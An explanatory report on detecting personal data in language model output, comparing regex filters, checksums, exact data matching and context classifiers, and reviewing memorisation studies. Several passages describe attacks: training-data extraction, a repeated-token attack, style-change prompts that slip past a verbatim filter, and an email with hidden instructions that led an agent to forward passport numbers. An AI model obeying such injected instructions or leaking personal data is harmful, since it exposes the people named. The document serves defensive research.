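# Can format-independent detectors catch obfuscated personal data in language model output?

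## What are these detectors, and what are they asked to find?

Data loss prevention (DLP) is the practice of finding sensitive content in an organisation's files and messages and keeping it where it belongs. The term covers both the policies that define what is sensitive and the software that enforces them. Much of what DLP protects is personal data, which is information that identifies or relates to a person. US sources and product names usually use the term PII (personally identifiable information).

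Language models can reproduce text from their training data, including names, addresses and phone numbers. An organisation that offers a model to the public may want to catch such details before a user sees them. DLP detectors are an obvious tool for this, but many of them recognise a phone number by the way people normally write it, and a language model may write it differently.

### What a DLP system does

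DLP systems cover data in three states: at rest (stored on a server or in the cloud), in motion (crossing a network) and in use (open on someone's computer). ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, describes agents on employees' machines that monitor or block what a user does, and systems at network and email gateways that inspect outgoing traffic.

Wherever it runs, the software has to identify the content and then act on it. In Purview, Microsoft's data-protection suite, an administrator writes a policy that names a place to monitor, a condition and an action. The condition might be 95 Social Security numbers in an email to someone outside the organisation. The action can be to show the sender a pop-up warning, block the message with or without an option to override the block by giving a reason, or quarantine a stored file. Microsoft advises customers to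 run a new policy in simulation mode first, with its actions switched off, because a badly tuned policy gets in the way of legitimate work.

Purview policies can already cover what employees send to ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek. Output screening software instead checks a model's response before it reaches the user or another system. This difference affects the choice of detector, because a company knows what its own customer records contain but rarely has a list of the personal details that a model picked up in training.

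### Patterns, checksums and keywords

The traditional way to identify personal data is a pattern filter, a detector built from fixed rules. It usually relies on a regular expression, a short formula that describes a set of character strings. In the common notation, `\d` stands for any digit and a number in braces gives the count, so `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}` describes groups of three, three and four digits separated by hyphens, which is how Americans often write phone numbers. Some part numbers and order references have the same format, so the expression alone is not enough to identify a phone number.

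Pattern filters therefore add other evidence, such as a checksum, which is an arithmetic test built into an identifier. Payment card numbers use the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. Only about one random digit string in ten passes, so the test removes most accidental matches. It can't check phone numbers or US Social Security numbers, which have no checksum.

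A keyword-proximity rule also checks for a telltale word within a set distance of the match. Microsoft's *What the sensitive information types in SharePoint Server 2016 look for* describes such a rule for card numbers. A 16-digit match that passes the Luhn test gets 65% confidence, which rises to 85% if a phrase such as "card number" or an expiry date also appears within 300 characters. These percentages reflect the amount of supporting evidence, not measured accuracy. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, accepting only high-confidence matches gives the fewest false alarms but may miss more real cases.

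Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server* lists 80 ready-made rules of this sort, for identifiers such as Argentine identity numbers and Belgian national numbers. Some are very literal. In the SharePoint list, for example, the rule for a New York driver's licence matches nine digits in three groups separated by spaces, but not the same nine digits run together.

### Two properties that are easy to confuse

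A detector is format-independent if it does not require the sensitive value to be written in one specified way. It is value-agnostic if it needs no list of the actual values it protects. A detector can have either property without the other. For example, the card-number recipe is value-agnostic but not format-independent, because it detects cards that nobody has registered with it, but only when the digits appear in the expected form.

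Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes a detector with neither property. The customer prepares a table of real records, up to 100 million rows, and uploads only hashes of them, which are one-way codes computed from the values. The software hashes strings from a message and compares the codes with the uploaded ones. The customer can set it to ignore delimiters and letter case, but it looks up a main value only after an ordinary pattern has matched it, so it never checks a number that the pattern misses.

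Document fingerprinting, also from Microsoft, is format-independent but not value-agnostic. It stores a hash that represents the wording of a blank form and can flag documents that share a set proportion of that wording, from 30% to 90%. The format of the values people fill in doesn't matter because fingerprinting doesn't examine them. It therefore has nothing to match when someone copies a phone number from the form into a chat message.

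Context detectors have both properties. They are trained models that use a stretch of text and the words around it to decide whether to label it as personal data. One example is Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI released for public download in April 2026. It splits text into tokens, as language models do. Tokens are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and Privacy Filter labels each one as background or as part of a category such as "private phone".

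| | Value-agnostic | Needs the values or documents in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to a format | Card-number rule: digit pattern, Luhn test, keyword nearby | Exact data match: hashed list of real records, consulted after a pattern match |
| Format-independent | Context detector: OpenAI Privacy Filter | Document fingerprint: partial match to the wording of a known form |

The left-hand column matters most for memorised data (training text that a model can reproduce), because few operators could list every person in a training set. An operator concerned only about its own customer file can also use the right-hand column.

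A format-independent detector does not require personal data to follow a set format, but it can still miss some of that data. Privacy Filter's design allows it to detect a phone number spelled in words, for example, but the model may not label one correctly. In the model card, the technical document released with the model, OpenAI (2026) warns that Privacy Filter can break or shift the boundaries of what it labels in mixed-format text, and can miss passwords and keys that are split up by other syntax.

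### One phone number, written five ways

An invented record can illustrate the alterations: Dana Reyes, phone 202-555-0142. The number belongs to nobody, because 555-0100 through 555-0199 are non-working numbers set aside for entertainment and advertising, according to *555 Line Numbers*, a page from NANPA, the administrator of North American phone numbers.

| Form | Text | Does `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}` match? |
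|---|---|---|
| Plain | Dana Reyes, phone 202-555-0142 | Yes |
| Reformatted, with spaces | Dana Reyes, phone 2 0 2 5 5 5 0 1 4 2 | No |
| Reformatted, in words | Dana Reyes, phone two zero two, five five five, zero one four two | No |
| Split | Dana Reyes has a phone number that begins 202-555. It ends in 0142. | No |
| Encoded, in Base64 | Dana Reyes, phone MjAyLTU1NS0wMTQy | No |

Reformatted data is still readable but written differently. Split data is spread across separate places, here two sentences, and the reader has to put it back together. Encoded data is written in a code. "Obfuscated" covers all of these, whether or not anyone meant to hide the data. For example, the transcript of a phone call may contain a number in words because somebody read it aloud.

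Base64 is the least familiar of the five forms. It is a standard way of representing any data with 64 ordinary characters, set out in full in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006). The encoder takes three characters at a time, stored as 24 bits, and splits them into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and selects one character from a fixed table. For the opening "202", the four numbers are 12, 35, 0 and 50, which the table turns into M, j, A and y. The encoding uses no key or other secret. Josefsson notes that it hides recognisable information from view but gives no real confidentiality, and that people have leaked passwords by assuming otherwise.

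Dana's name is personal data and appears unchanged in every row, but the expression misses it each time, including in the first row, because names have no digit pattern to match. The word "phone" also appears in every row. It is a context clue, a nearby word that indicates what the value is, and a context detector can use it where the digits are unrecognisable.

### Counting hits and false alarms

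OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes a sample email that shows why a detector needs more than one score. The model correctly masks a phone number from the same fictional range as Dana's, but it also masks a product's launch date. The model card limits the date label to birth dates and other dates that identify a private person, so masking the launch date looks like a false alarm by OpenAI's definition.

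Suppose an operator screens 1,000 model responses, 20 of which contain somebody's phone number. The detector flags 25 responses, and 15 of those contain a phone number.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of real cases found: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't get a good F1 by flagging every response. Flagging all 1,000 would give perfect recall, 2% precision and an F1 of about 4%.

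The base rate is the share of screened texts that contain what the detector is looking for, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision depends heavily on it. Suppose the same 20 cases were among 10,000 responses and the detector worked just as well. It would still find 15 of them. But it wrongly flagged 10 of the 980 harmless responses in the first batch, and at that rate it would wrongly flag about 102 of the 9,980 in the second. Precision would fall from 60% to 13%, while recall would stay the same.

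False alarms are a bigger problem at high volume. Liu and Kuhn (2010) wrote in *Data Loss Prevention* that a typical enterprise sent and received millions of emails a day. The detector in this example would raise about ten thousand false alarms for every million harmless messages, and either someone would have to review them or the system would block legitimate text.

Some published scores count whole responses, as above, while others count individual spans, the exact stretches of text that hold a name or number. If a response contains the name "Dana Reyes" and her phone number, a detector that flags only the name succeeds on the response but misses one of the two spans.

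### The question in testable form

OpenAI measured 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall, an F1 of 96%, for Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in several languages. These high scores pool every item in the benchmark, so they can hide how well the filter detects altered data.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 phone numbers, 900 are plain and 100 are altered. A pattern filter finds all the plain numbers and none of the altered ones. A second detector that finds the same 900 has 90% recall but adds nothing to the filter. A third finds only 500 of the plain numbers but 60 of the altered ones. Its recall is only 56%, but it is the one worth running alongside the filter because it finds 60 of the 100 numbers the filter misses.

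It is therefore more useful to measure what share of the altered items missed by a pattern filter another detector finds, and how many false alarms it raises, than to measure its overall accuracy. In Dana's case, the simple expression misses four of the five forms. A detector that caught only the spaced and spelled-out versions would score two out of four.

The answer depends partly on which pattern filter serves as the baseline. A filter that allowed optional spaces between digits would also find the second row of Dana's table, so the other detector would have fewer misses to recover, and those would probably be harder. The answer also depends on the text used to count false alarms. A detector that rarely misfires on office email may do much worse on model responses full of code, worked sums and made-up examples. These often contain strings that look like phone or account numbers, but almost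 none of them belong to anyone.

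## What personal data do language models emit, and in what form?

Language models emit real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Most published tests measure whether a model repeats personal data exactly as it appeared in the training text. How often models emit it in altered form is mostly unknown.

### How a model comes to repeat a training string

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. This mostly teaches the model general patterns, such as that a phone number often follows "call me at". But if the same number follows the same words many times, the model may learn the number as well.

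The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose Dana's phone number takes six tokens. If the model gives each one a probability of 90%, it will write the complete number in about 53% of attempts. At 10% each, it will do so about once in a million attempts. Many researchers remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt either always produces the number or never does.

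*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers split a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. They give the model the prefix and compare its continuation with the real suffix. Most count only exact matches. To test for Dana's number, they would need to find a training document that contains it and cut the text just before the first digit.

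*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an outsider could extract names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 just by querying it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that failing to extract a string proves little, because a different prompt might still produce it.

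### Exact repetition in the Pythia models

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often language models repeat each type of personal data. They ran pattern detectors over the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens of text, and checked a sample of the detections by hand, which left 483 genuine email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers.

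They then tested six Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile and range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each item and used greedy decoding. The largest model repeated 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest repeated 2.7%.

| Type of item | Items | Repeated exactly, 160 million parameters | Repeated exactly, 6.9 billion parameters |
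|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP address | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| US phone number | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| US phone number with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The item counts are calculated from the published percentages. The phone results are based on very little data. The 3.3% rate is two phone numbers out of 61, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 11%. The rise with model size is much clearer for email and IP addresses than for phone numbers.

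Partial repetition was more common. The largest model gave the correct area code for 12 of the 61 phone numbers but repeated only 2 numbers in full. It also reproduced 26% of email usernames and 31% of email domains. Subramani and colleagues argue that such fragments are a privacy risk in themselves, since an area code can indicate where someone lives. Some of these matches may be inferred rather than memorized, because a model can work out a likely area code from a city named in the prompt. A pattern filter that matches only ten-digit numbers won't flag an area code on its own.

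Pythia is an old family of research models, far smaller than those companies now offer to the public. Researchers still use it because its training data is open, so they can check whether the data contained a given item. The test conditions are also unusual, since few users would type the exact words that precede a stranger's phone number on a web page.

### Scoring near misses

To give credit for partial repetition, Subramani and colleagues defined a measure called ParrotScore:

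ParrotScore(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / |s₂|

Here s₁ is the model's output, s₂ is the real item and |s₂| is the item's length in characters. The Levenshtein distance, d, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. If the output is longer than the item, the score uses the part of the output that has the same length as the item and matches it best.

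Suppose a model writes Dana's number, 202-555-0142, as 202-555-0197. Two digits are wrong, so the distance is 2. The number has 12 characters, including the hyphens, so the score is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83, even though someone who dialled the model's version would not reach Dana.

If the model instead writes the correct number in words, a reader learns the whole number, but the score is 0 because the words and "202-555-0142" have no characters in common. The Base64 version scores about 0.08 because one zero happens to line up. ParrotScore therefore measures similarity of spelling, and its scores are lowest for the kinds of output that a format-independent detector is meant to catch.

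Average scores can also overstate memorisation, because a number with its hyphens in the right places scores at least 0.17 even if every digit is wrong. When the researchers cut the prompt to ten tokens, the largest Pythia model still averaged 0.34 across all types, which they took as a sign of widespread memorisation. Some of that average may come from shared formatting and easily guessed parts, such as common email domains.

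### Memory, guesswork and invention

Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model has memorised something. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested multilingual models in 32 languages, using the 100 tokens before each item as the prompt. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, repeated 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of these cases the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number only a digit or two different from the phone number, or a person's name that was also used in the email address. For prompts that revealed less than half of the value, repetition fell almost to zero.

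Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model correctly completes text that wasn't in its training data. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with open training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. It correctly completed 7.54% of the ten-token endings from its training data, but also about 1.8% of comparable endings from after the cutoff. Roughly a quarter of the completions that appeared memorised were therefore merely predictable. With 50-token endings, the rate for text from after the cutoff was close to zero.

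The warning applies to phone numbers and email addresses because they are short. The figure of a quarter may not apply, because ten arbitrary digits are harder to guess than ten tokens of encyclopedia prose, and an email address made from someone's first and last name may be easier.

It makes little difference to a person whose details appear in the output whether the model remembered or guessed them. On this basis, *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) counts any real address from the training data as a leak. The paper also shows that much of what looks like personal data is invented. In 5,000 responses to prompts such as "please send an email to", GPT-Neo 1.3B, another old open model, wrote an average of 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses. Only 27 matched addresses in the part of its training data that the researchers checked, a collection of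 emails from the energy company Enron. For phone numbers, 15 out of 939 matched.

Some of the other strings may be real addresses from elsewhere in the training data, so 27 is a minimum. Still, the output would probably contain many more invented addresses than real ones, and an output screen can't reliably distinguish them by pattern or surrounding words.

Contact details that appeared often in the training data were much easier to recover. Across all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 0.2% of the email addresses that occurred once and 26.9% of those that occurred at least 50 times. The rate for phone numbers rose from 1.4% to 26.3%. Contact details in email signatures are especially exposed because every reply repeats them.

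The larger GPT-J model produced real Enron addresses even when the prompts contained no private text. Given only blank email headers, it produced an average of 374 in 5,000 responses, almost as many as when the researchers supplied the opening words of real emails.

### Newer and production models

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) applied the prefix test to more recent open models, with 200 tokens of preceding text. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B repeated 329 of 4,695 email addresses (7.0%) and 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (12.9%). The phone rate is about four times that of the largest Pythia model. The longer prompts and prompts that already contain a similar number may each account for some of the difference. The low Pythia figure is therefore not enough to conclude that models rarely repeat phone numbers.

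The exact wording of the prompt strongly affected how many email addresses the models leaked. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English text before an address, the models leaked only about a quarter to a third as many. Faithful translation reduced leakage less, and Llama 3.2 3B still leaked 59% as many addresses with French prompts as with English ones.

Retraining a model can also change what it leaks. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted once each. They then searched the model's output from 25,000 short prompts for those addresses. Doubling the number of addresses in the training set raised the number they could extract from 57 to 283. Addresses already in the set also became more exposed, with the first tenth leaking more than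 seven times as often once the model had also trained on the other nine tenths.

When Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses that the model had leaked and retrained it, the same prompts made it leak others. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion. In other experiments, some addresses surfaced only late in training, after the model had seen other text with overlapping names. A list of the values that one version of a model leaks may therefore be out of date for the next version, which strengthens the case for value-agnostic detectors.

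Developers' own tests of production models give much lower figures. In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google prompted its models with 50-token prefixes from more than 700,000 training documents. Its own DLP service detected no personal information in the text that Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models had memorised. Google also tried an attack published by Nasr and colleagues in 2023, which fills the prompt with a repeated token to make the model stop behaving like a chat assistant. The Gemini 2.5 models did so in about 59% of attempts, but only about 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data, and much of that was standard code or web content.

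These results aren't directly comparable with the Pythia ones because Google sampled training text in general, whereas Subramani and colleagues chose only passages that led up to personal data. Phone numbers are rare in a general sample, so Google's test could miss a model that repeats many of the phone numbers in its training data. The decline in memorisation still seems real, however. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports falling rates across successive versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models. It also reports no memorisation in a version trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence a model.

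More recent production models can still repeat widely copied records. In a test for *CoRTeC* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash reproduced 24 consecutive rows of a public census file word for word, starting from the header and the first characters of the first row. It failed on all 25 rows chosen at random from the rest of the file. The opening rows appear in many programming tutorials, so the result is consistent with the finding that repetition increases memorisation.

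### How the output comes to be altered

A test for exact repetition counts a phone number correctly written out in words as a failure. The largest Pythia model didn't repeat 96.7% of the plain US phone numbers exactly, but this doesn't rule out that it would give them in another form. To measure altered output, researchers would have to convert each response to a standard form, or have someone read it, before comparing it with the original. The available evidence differs depending on how the output came to be altered.

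Sometimes the training text already contains the altered form, as in a call transcript or an email address that someone wrote in words to hide it from spammers. A model that memorised such text would repeat it as written. None of these studies measured how often this happens, and their methods tend to exclude such cases. Subramani and colleagues found all 483 of their items with regular expressions, and Luo and colleagues accepted only phone numbers that began with a plus sign and a country code, so neither test included numbers written in words.

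Imperfect recall is the only cause with published rates, but those rates describe passages of text rather than personal data. Google counts a continuation as approximately memorised if it differs from the original by no more than 10%, or about five tokens in 50. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation. The differences could fall anywhere in the passage, though, and Google found no personal information in the memorised text. *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025) excludes near matches because some may be coincidences. A recall error that changes a digit usually leaves a number's format intact, so a filter still matches it, but an error that drops a digit can prevent a match.

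A user can also ask for a different format, such as a number spelled out for a recording. According to the summary in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used a filter that blocked every verbatim repetition of training text, but slightly modified prompts that asked for another style still drew out memorised information. This shows that such requests can get past a simple filter, but not how common the problem is in ordinary use. The translation experiments by Nazare and colleagues don't show that either, because they changed the language of the prompt but counted only exact copies of the original value.

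An agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, may also put personal data into a link, a file or a message. Google tested a related risk for *Gemini 2.5*. An attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward made-up passport numbers from an earlier conversation. The most effective attack succeeded in 63.8% of 500 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

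Those rates apply to deliberate attacks on 2025 models, and the passport numbers came from the conversation rather than from training data. Google did not report how often the agent changed the numbers' format, so the frequency of altered data in links and files remains unmeasured. A screen that checks only the agent's reply to the user would also miss the outgoing email, even if the passport number were in plain digits.

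## Why do regular expressions miss altered identifiers?

Software compares a text with a regular expression one character at a time, without representing the phone number that the characters spell out. If someone inserts an unexpected character among the ten digits of a phone number, the comparison fails at that character, even though the digits are the same.

### A match, character by character

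When software searches the text "Dana Reyes, phone 202-555-0142" using the expression `\d{3}-\d{3}-\d{4}`, it first tries to start a match at the "D". The match must start with a digit, so the attempt fails and the software moves one character to the right. It fails 18 times before it reaches the first 2. From there, `\d{3}` matches 202, the hyphen in the expression matches the hyphen in the text, and the remaining characters match in the same way, giving a 12-character match.

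In the spaced version, the first 2 again matches the opening `\d`, but the next character is a space where the expression requires a second digit. Starting from a later digit also fails because no two digits are adjacent. The worded version contains no digits, so every attempt fails at the first step.

| Form | Longest partial match | Expression requires next | Text contains next |
|---|---|---|---|
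| Plain | 202-555-0142 (complete) | – | – |
| Spaced | 2 | a digit | a space |
| In words | none | a digit | a letter |
| Split | 202-555 | a hyphen | a full stop |
| Base64 | 1 | a digit | the letter N |

The split version gets more than halfway, but the software reports only complete matches, so seven correct characters count for no more than none.

### The usual repairs

The simplest fix is to make separators optional. The expression `\d([ .-]?\d){9}` matches ten digits with an optional space, dot or hyphen between neighboring digits, so it catches both the plain and the spaced number. If the pattern also allows commas, runs of several separators, and the words "zero" to "nine" in place of digits, it catches the worded number too. A better pattern is therefore enough to catch two of Dana's four altered forms.

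The split form is harder to match. A pattern would have to skip the words "It ends in", but one that allowed arbitrary words between the digits would match any ten digits scattered through a document.

Adding one pattern can greatly improve recall when the missing format is common. According to the documentation for a French-language detector on LM Studio, an application for running language models on a personal computer, adding a pattern for international phone numbers raised recall from 9.5% to about 51%, with no measurable loss of precision. An earlier version was too loose because it did not check for further digits on either side of a match. It found "phone numbers" inside longer account and identity numbers, which caused about 5,000 false alarms.

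Optional separators carry a similar risk. The time stamp "2026-12-05 14:30" has ten digits before the colon, with single separators between them, so the looser expression matches them as the phone number 202-612-0514. Many filters then check the area code, but the time stamp passes because 202 is the code for Washington, D.C., and 612 is a valid form for the next three digits.

Card numbers allow a stricter check. On the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the Luhn test goes as follows:

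- Doubling every second digit from the right turns seven ones into twos, which add up to 14, and the 4 at the far left into 8.
- The other eight digits are all ones and add 8.
- The total is 14 + 8 + 8 = 30, a multiple of ten, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

This number is a poor choice for testing a DLP system. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check* gives it as an example of a number that customers might exclude from their own patterns, and Purview's built-in card detector ignores reserved test numbers, according to Microsoft's *Credit card number*.

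A checksum can reject a pattern's false matches, which makes a looser pattern practical, but it can't recover a card number that the pattern missed.

Keyword-proximity rules matter most where a filter applies no checksum. For example, Microsoft's Exchange rule for US bank routing numbers accepts any nine consecutive digits if the first is one of seven allowed values, and looks for a related keyword nearby. But a rule that requires a keyword misses any number that appears without one.

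### Why nobody can list every variant

If a writer can give each digit as a numeral, a word or a look-alike letter, Dana's ten-digit number has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible spellings. If each of the nine gaps can also hold nothing, a space, a dot or a hyphen, the total rises to about 15.5 billion. A regular expression can cover all 59,049 spellings without listing them, using ten short groups that each allow the three choices for one digit.

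A regular expression can't cover a form that its author did not think of. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks* that users and applications insert, replace and cut characters unpredictably, and that the computing resources needed to allow for every possible change grow exponentially with the length of the protected text. Software may need a table with 2ⁿ entries if it works out all the possibilities in advance, or 2ⁿ attempts if it tries them one after another, where n is the number of states, or steps, in the pattern. For n = 10 that is about a thousand, and for n = 100 it is more than 10³⁰.

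Shu and colleagues worked with whole documents, some megabytes long, and compared them with stored copies instead of using regular expressions. Their argument about running time is weaker for a ten-digit number, and some regular-expression software avoids exponential running time by following all the alternatives at once. Their other point, that a pattern doesn't match a variation unless someone has specified it, applies to text of any length.

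A regular expression would have to specify many forms to catch the altered phone numbers in online escort advertisements, which investigators search for signs of trafficking. In *Character-Based Models for Adversarial Phone Number Extraction*, Chambers, Forman and colleagues (2019) found that writers replaced digits with number words, similar-sounding words and similar-looking characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, then had about 138,000 characters. The author of a pattern would have to decide which of them a reader might take for a digit, and also allow for mixtures of all these methods.

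A large set of rules can still work well. *An Entity Resolution approach to isolate instances of Human Trafficking online* (2015) reports 99.8% precision and 99.5% recall for a rule-based phone number extractor tested on 1,000 randomly chosen advertisements. But when Chambers and colleagues gave the same extractor 250 altered numbers, it found none of them.

The extractor scored zero because of how the researchers built the test. About half of the examples came from advertisements in which the extractor had found nothing, and students wrote the rest specifically to beat it. The researchers found only about 200 such advertisements among roughly 70,000 that contained any descriptive text, or 0.3%. The 99.5% is also inflated by easy cases, because 72% of the advertisements in the full collection were a single line with a plain number. The rules rarely failed, but their failures were concentrated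 among disguised numbers. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) still uses the extractor, together with a trained model that reads altered digits character by character.

### What looser patterns let in

Relativity, which makes document-review software for lawyers, publishes patterns that allow letters that look like digits. The UK phone number pattern in its *Regular expression examples* accepts an A in place of a 4, and O, I, l, Z, E, A, S or B among the later digits. This pattern finds numbers with some letters in place of digits, but it also matches an invented part number such as A4B0E5S81234.

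The best evidence on how much rules can reduce such errors comes from Subramani and colleagues, whose detectors supplied the 483 items for the Pythia memorisation tests. They called the detectors R&R, for "regexes and rules", and built them to improve on an earlier set by Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, known as WIMBD. The R&R phone pattern rejects a match if another digit follows it, and a second pattern handles numbers that begin with +1, which WIMBD could not detect. Further rules then discard a match if:

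- a word such as "patent", "serial" or "tracking" appears in the 20 characters before it
- the 50 characters before it contain too few letters, as in a long table of figures
- the area code doesn't exist or the next three digits are invalid
- it is a known placeholder, such as 1234567890.

These rules can also discard real numbers. "Case" is on the word list, for example, so the detector would reject Dana's number in "About your case, call 202-555-0142".

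The researchers ran both systems on the Pile and checked 1,750 detections by hand, 250 for each type of data that each system covered. The sample covered five kinds of text, from academic papers to dialogue. R&R had higher precision in 17 of 20 comparisons. For phone numbers, it raised precision from almost zero to about 0.3, so about seven in ten of its phone number detections were still wrong.

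Some of the remaining errors are very hard to remove with rules. Subramani and colleagues give the example of MAXINT=2147483647, a programming constant equal to the largest value a common integer type can hold. It has ten digits and begins with 214, a Dallas area code. R&R includes this constant in its list of placeholders, but no list could include every number a program might print. One of WIMBD's false matches in the Pile was a variable's value, 2083899728, which begins with an Idaho area code.

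The audit measured precision but not recall, which matters more than usual here because the two teams disagree about how many phone numbers the Pile contains. Elazar and colleagues checked 100 of their own phone detections in the Pile and judged 65% to be correct. WIMBD made 58.5 million such detections, which would mean about 38 million real phone numbers. Subramani and colleagues estimate that R&R's 1.28 million detections of numbers without +1 contain only about 278,000 real ones. If the first estimate is right, R&R misses more than 99% of the phone numbers in the Pile. If WIMBD's precision is really about 0.5%, which fits the later audit's "nearly 0", the two systems find about the same number of real phone numbers, and the extra detections that R&R avoids are almost all false positives.

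Differences in sampling may explain part of the gap, since the later audit deliberately covered kinds of text that a random sample might barely include. The annotators may also have differed over what counts as a phone number. Neither team measured how many real numbers its detector missed.

Precision also varies widely with the type of text. WIMBD's precision for phone numbers was 92% on C4, a collection of web pages, but only 9% on The Stack, a collection of source code.

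### A gateway that misses full-width digits

API7's gateway passes messages between applications and language models, and can screen requests and responses with built-in patterns. According to its manual, *PII Detection and Redaction*, the detectors for US Social Security numbers and IP addresses do not match full-width digits, the wide versions of ordinary digits common in Chinese and Japanese text. These digits look like the same number to a reader, but the computer stores them as different characters.

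The cause is the word boundary, which many patterns use to require that a match begin and end where a word does. Up to version 1.9.0, the gateway treated Chinese characters as part of a word, so it found no boundary between a Chinese label and a card number written directly after it, and missed the card number. Later versions recognise boundaries using only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation. This fixed the problem with Chinese labels, but the two detectors stopped matching full-width digits, which are outside ASCII. One way to avoid the trade-off is normalisation, which would convert the digits to their ordinary form before matching.

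The manual describes another miss that involves no unusual characters. In "ref 4026 4111 1111 1111 1111", the reference number looks like the start of a card number, so the software tests the first 16 digits. Their Luhn total is 42, which is not a multiple of 10, so they fail. The failed match includes most of the real card number, and the software doesn't try again from 4111, so it misses the card.

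### Where patterns work well

API7 can list these gaps because its patterns are open to inspection. When a pattern misses a number, an engineer can find the character at which it failed and change the rule. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) recommend turning each failure found in use into a new pattern, then rerunning all the earlier test cases to check that the change hasn't broken anything.

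Patterns are also fast. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, which combines patterns with a trained model that recognises names. On 100 synthetic résumés, patterns alone took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per document, and Presidio took 37.59. The patterns found all 600 formatted items, such as phone numbers and dates of birth, but missed all 100 names that the software did not already know. The difference in speed hardly matters for a single chat response, since the language model itself took about nine seconds, but it matters much more for a training set of billions of documents.

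All the résumés had the same layout and used formats that the patterns covered, so the perfect score shows only that patterns work when identifiers keep the expected format. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) tested patterns on synthetic payment messages from AI agents, with slightly varied formats. The patterns found every email address, bank account number, card number and Social Security number, but only 25 of 32 phone numbers. The main cause of the misses was an international format without separators, such as +14155550182.

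Patterns can even do better than language models on identifiers with rigid formats. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents, cites tests by Xu and colleagues in which several language models did worse than a pattern-based baseline on Social Security numbers. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Presidio's patterns caught every Social Security number and IP address in their messy test text, though they missed email addresses spelled out in words. In *PII detection*, the network company Cloudflare recommends regular expressions for identifiers with a known, predictable format and an AI model for personal data in unexpected formats. It lets customers run both on the same prompt.

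## How do DLP systems recognise content without a fixed format?

DLP products have long offered two alternatives to pattern matching. One compares text with records or documents that the customer has registered in advance, and can recognise them even after some changes. The other is a classifier, a model that learns from examples to sort documents into categories such as "confidential" and "public". Both are better suited to company files, such as contracts and customer records, than to a stranger's phone number in a chatbot's reply.

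Both are still in commercial use. Broadcom's *Symantec Data Loss Prevention*, a product brief from May 2026, lists exact data matching, "indexed document matching" (Symantec's version of document fingerprinting) and a classifier called Vector Machine Learning. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching*, part of a guide to Purview, starts with patterns and then adds exact data match, trainable classifiers and fingerprinting. Google's Sensitive Data Protection accepts lists of tens of millions of terms to look for, according to Google Cloud's *Create a large custom dictionary detector*.

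### Looking up known values

Exact data matching uses hashes of the customer's records. Microsoft adds a salt, an extra value that changes the hashes, so that nobody can identify phone numbers by looking up their hashes in a ready-made table. When the software finds a main value, such as a Social Security number, it looks nearby for other values from the same row, such as the person's last name or date of birth. A match on several values is unlikely to be a coincidence.

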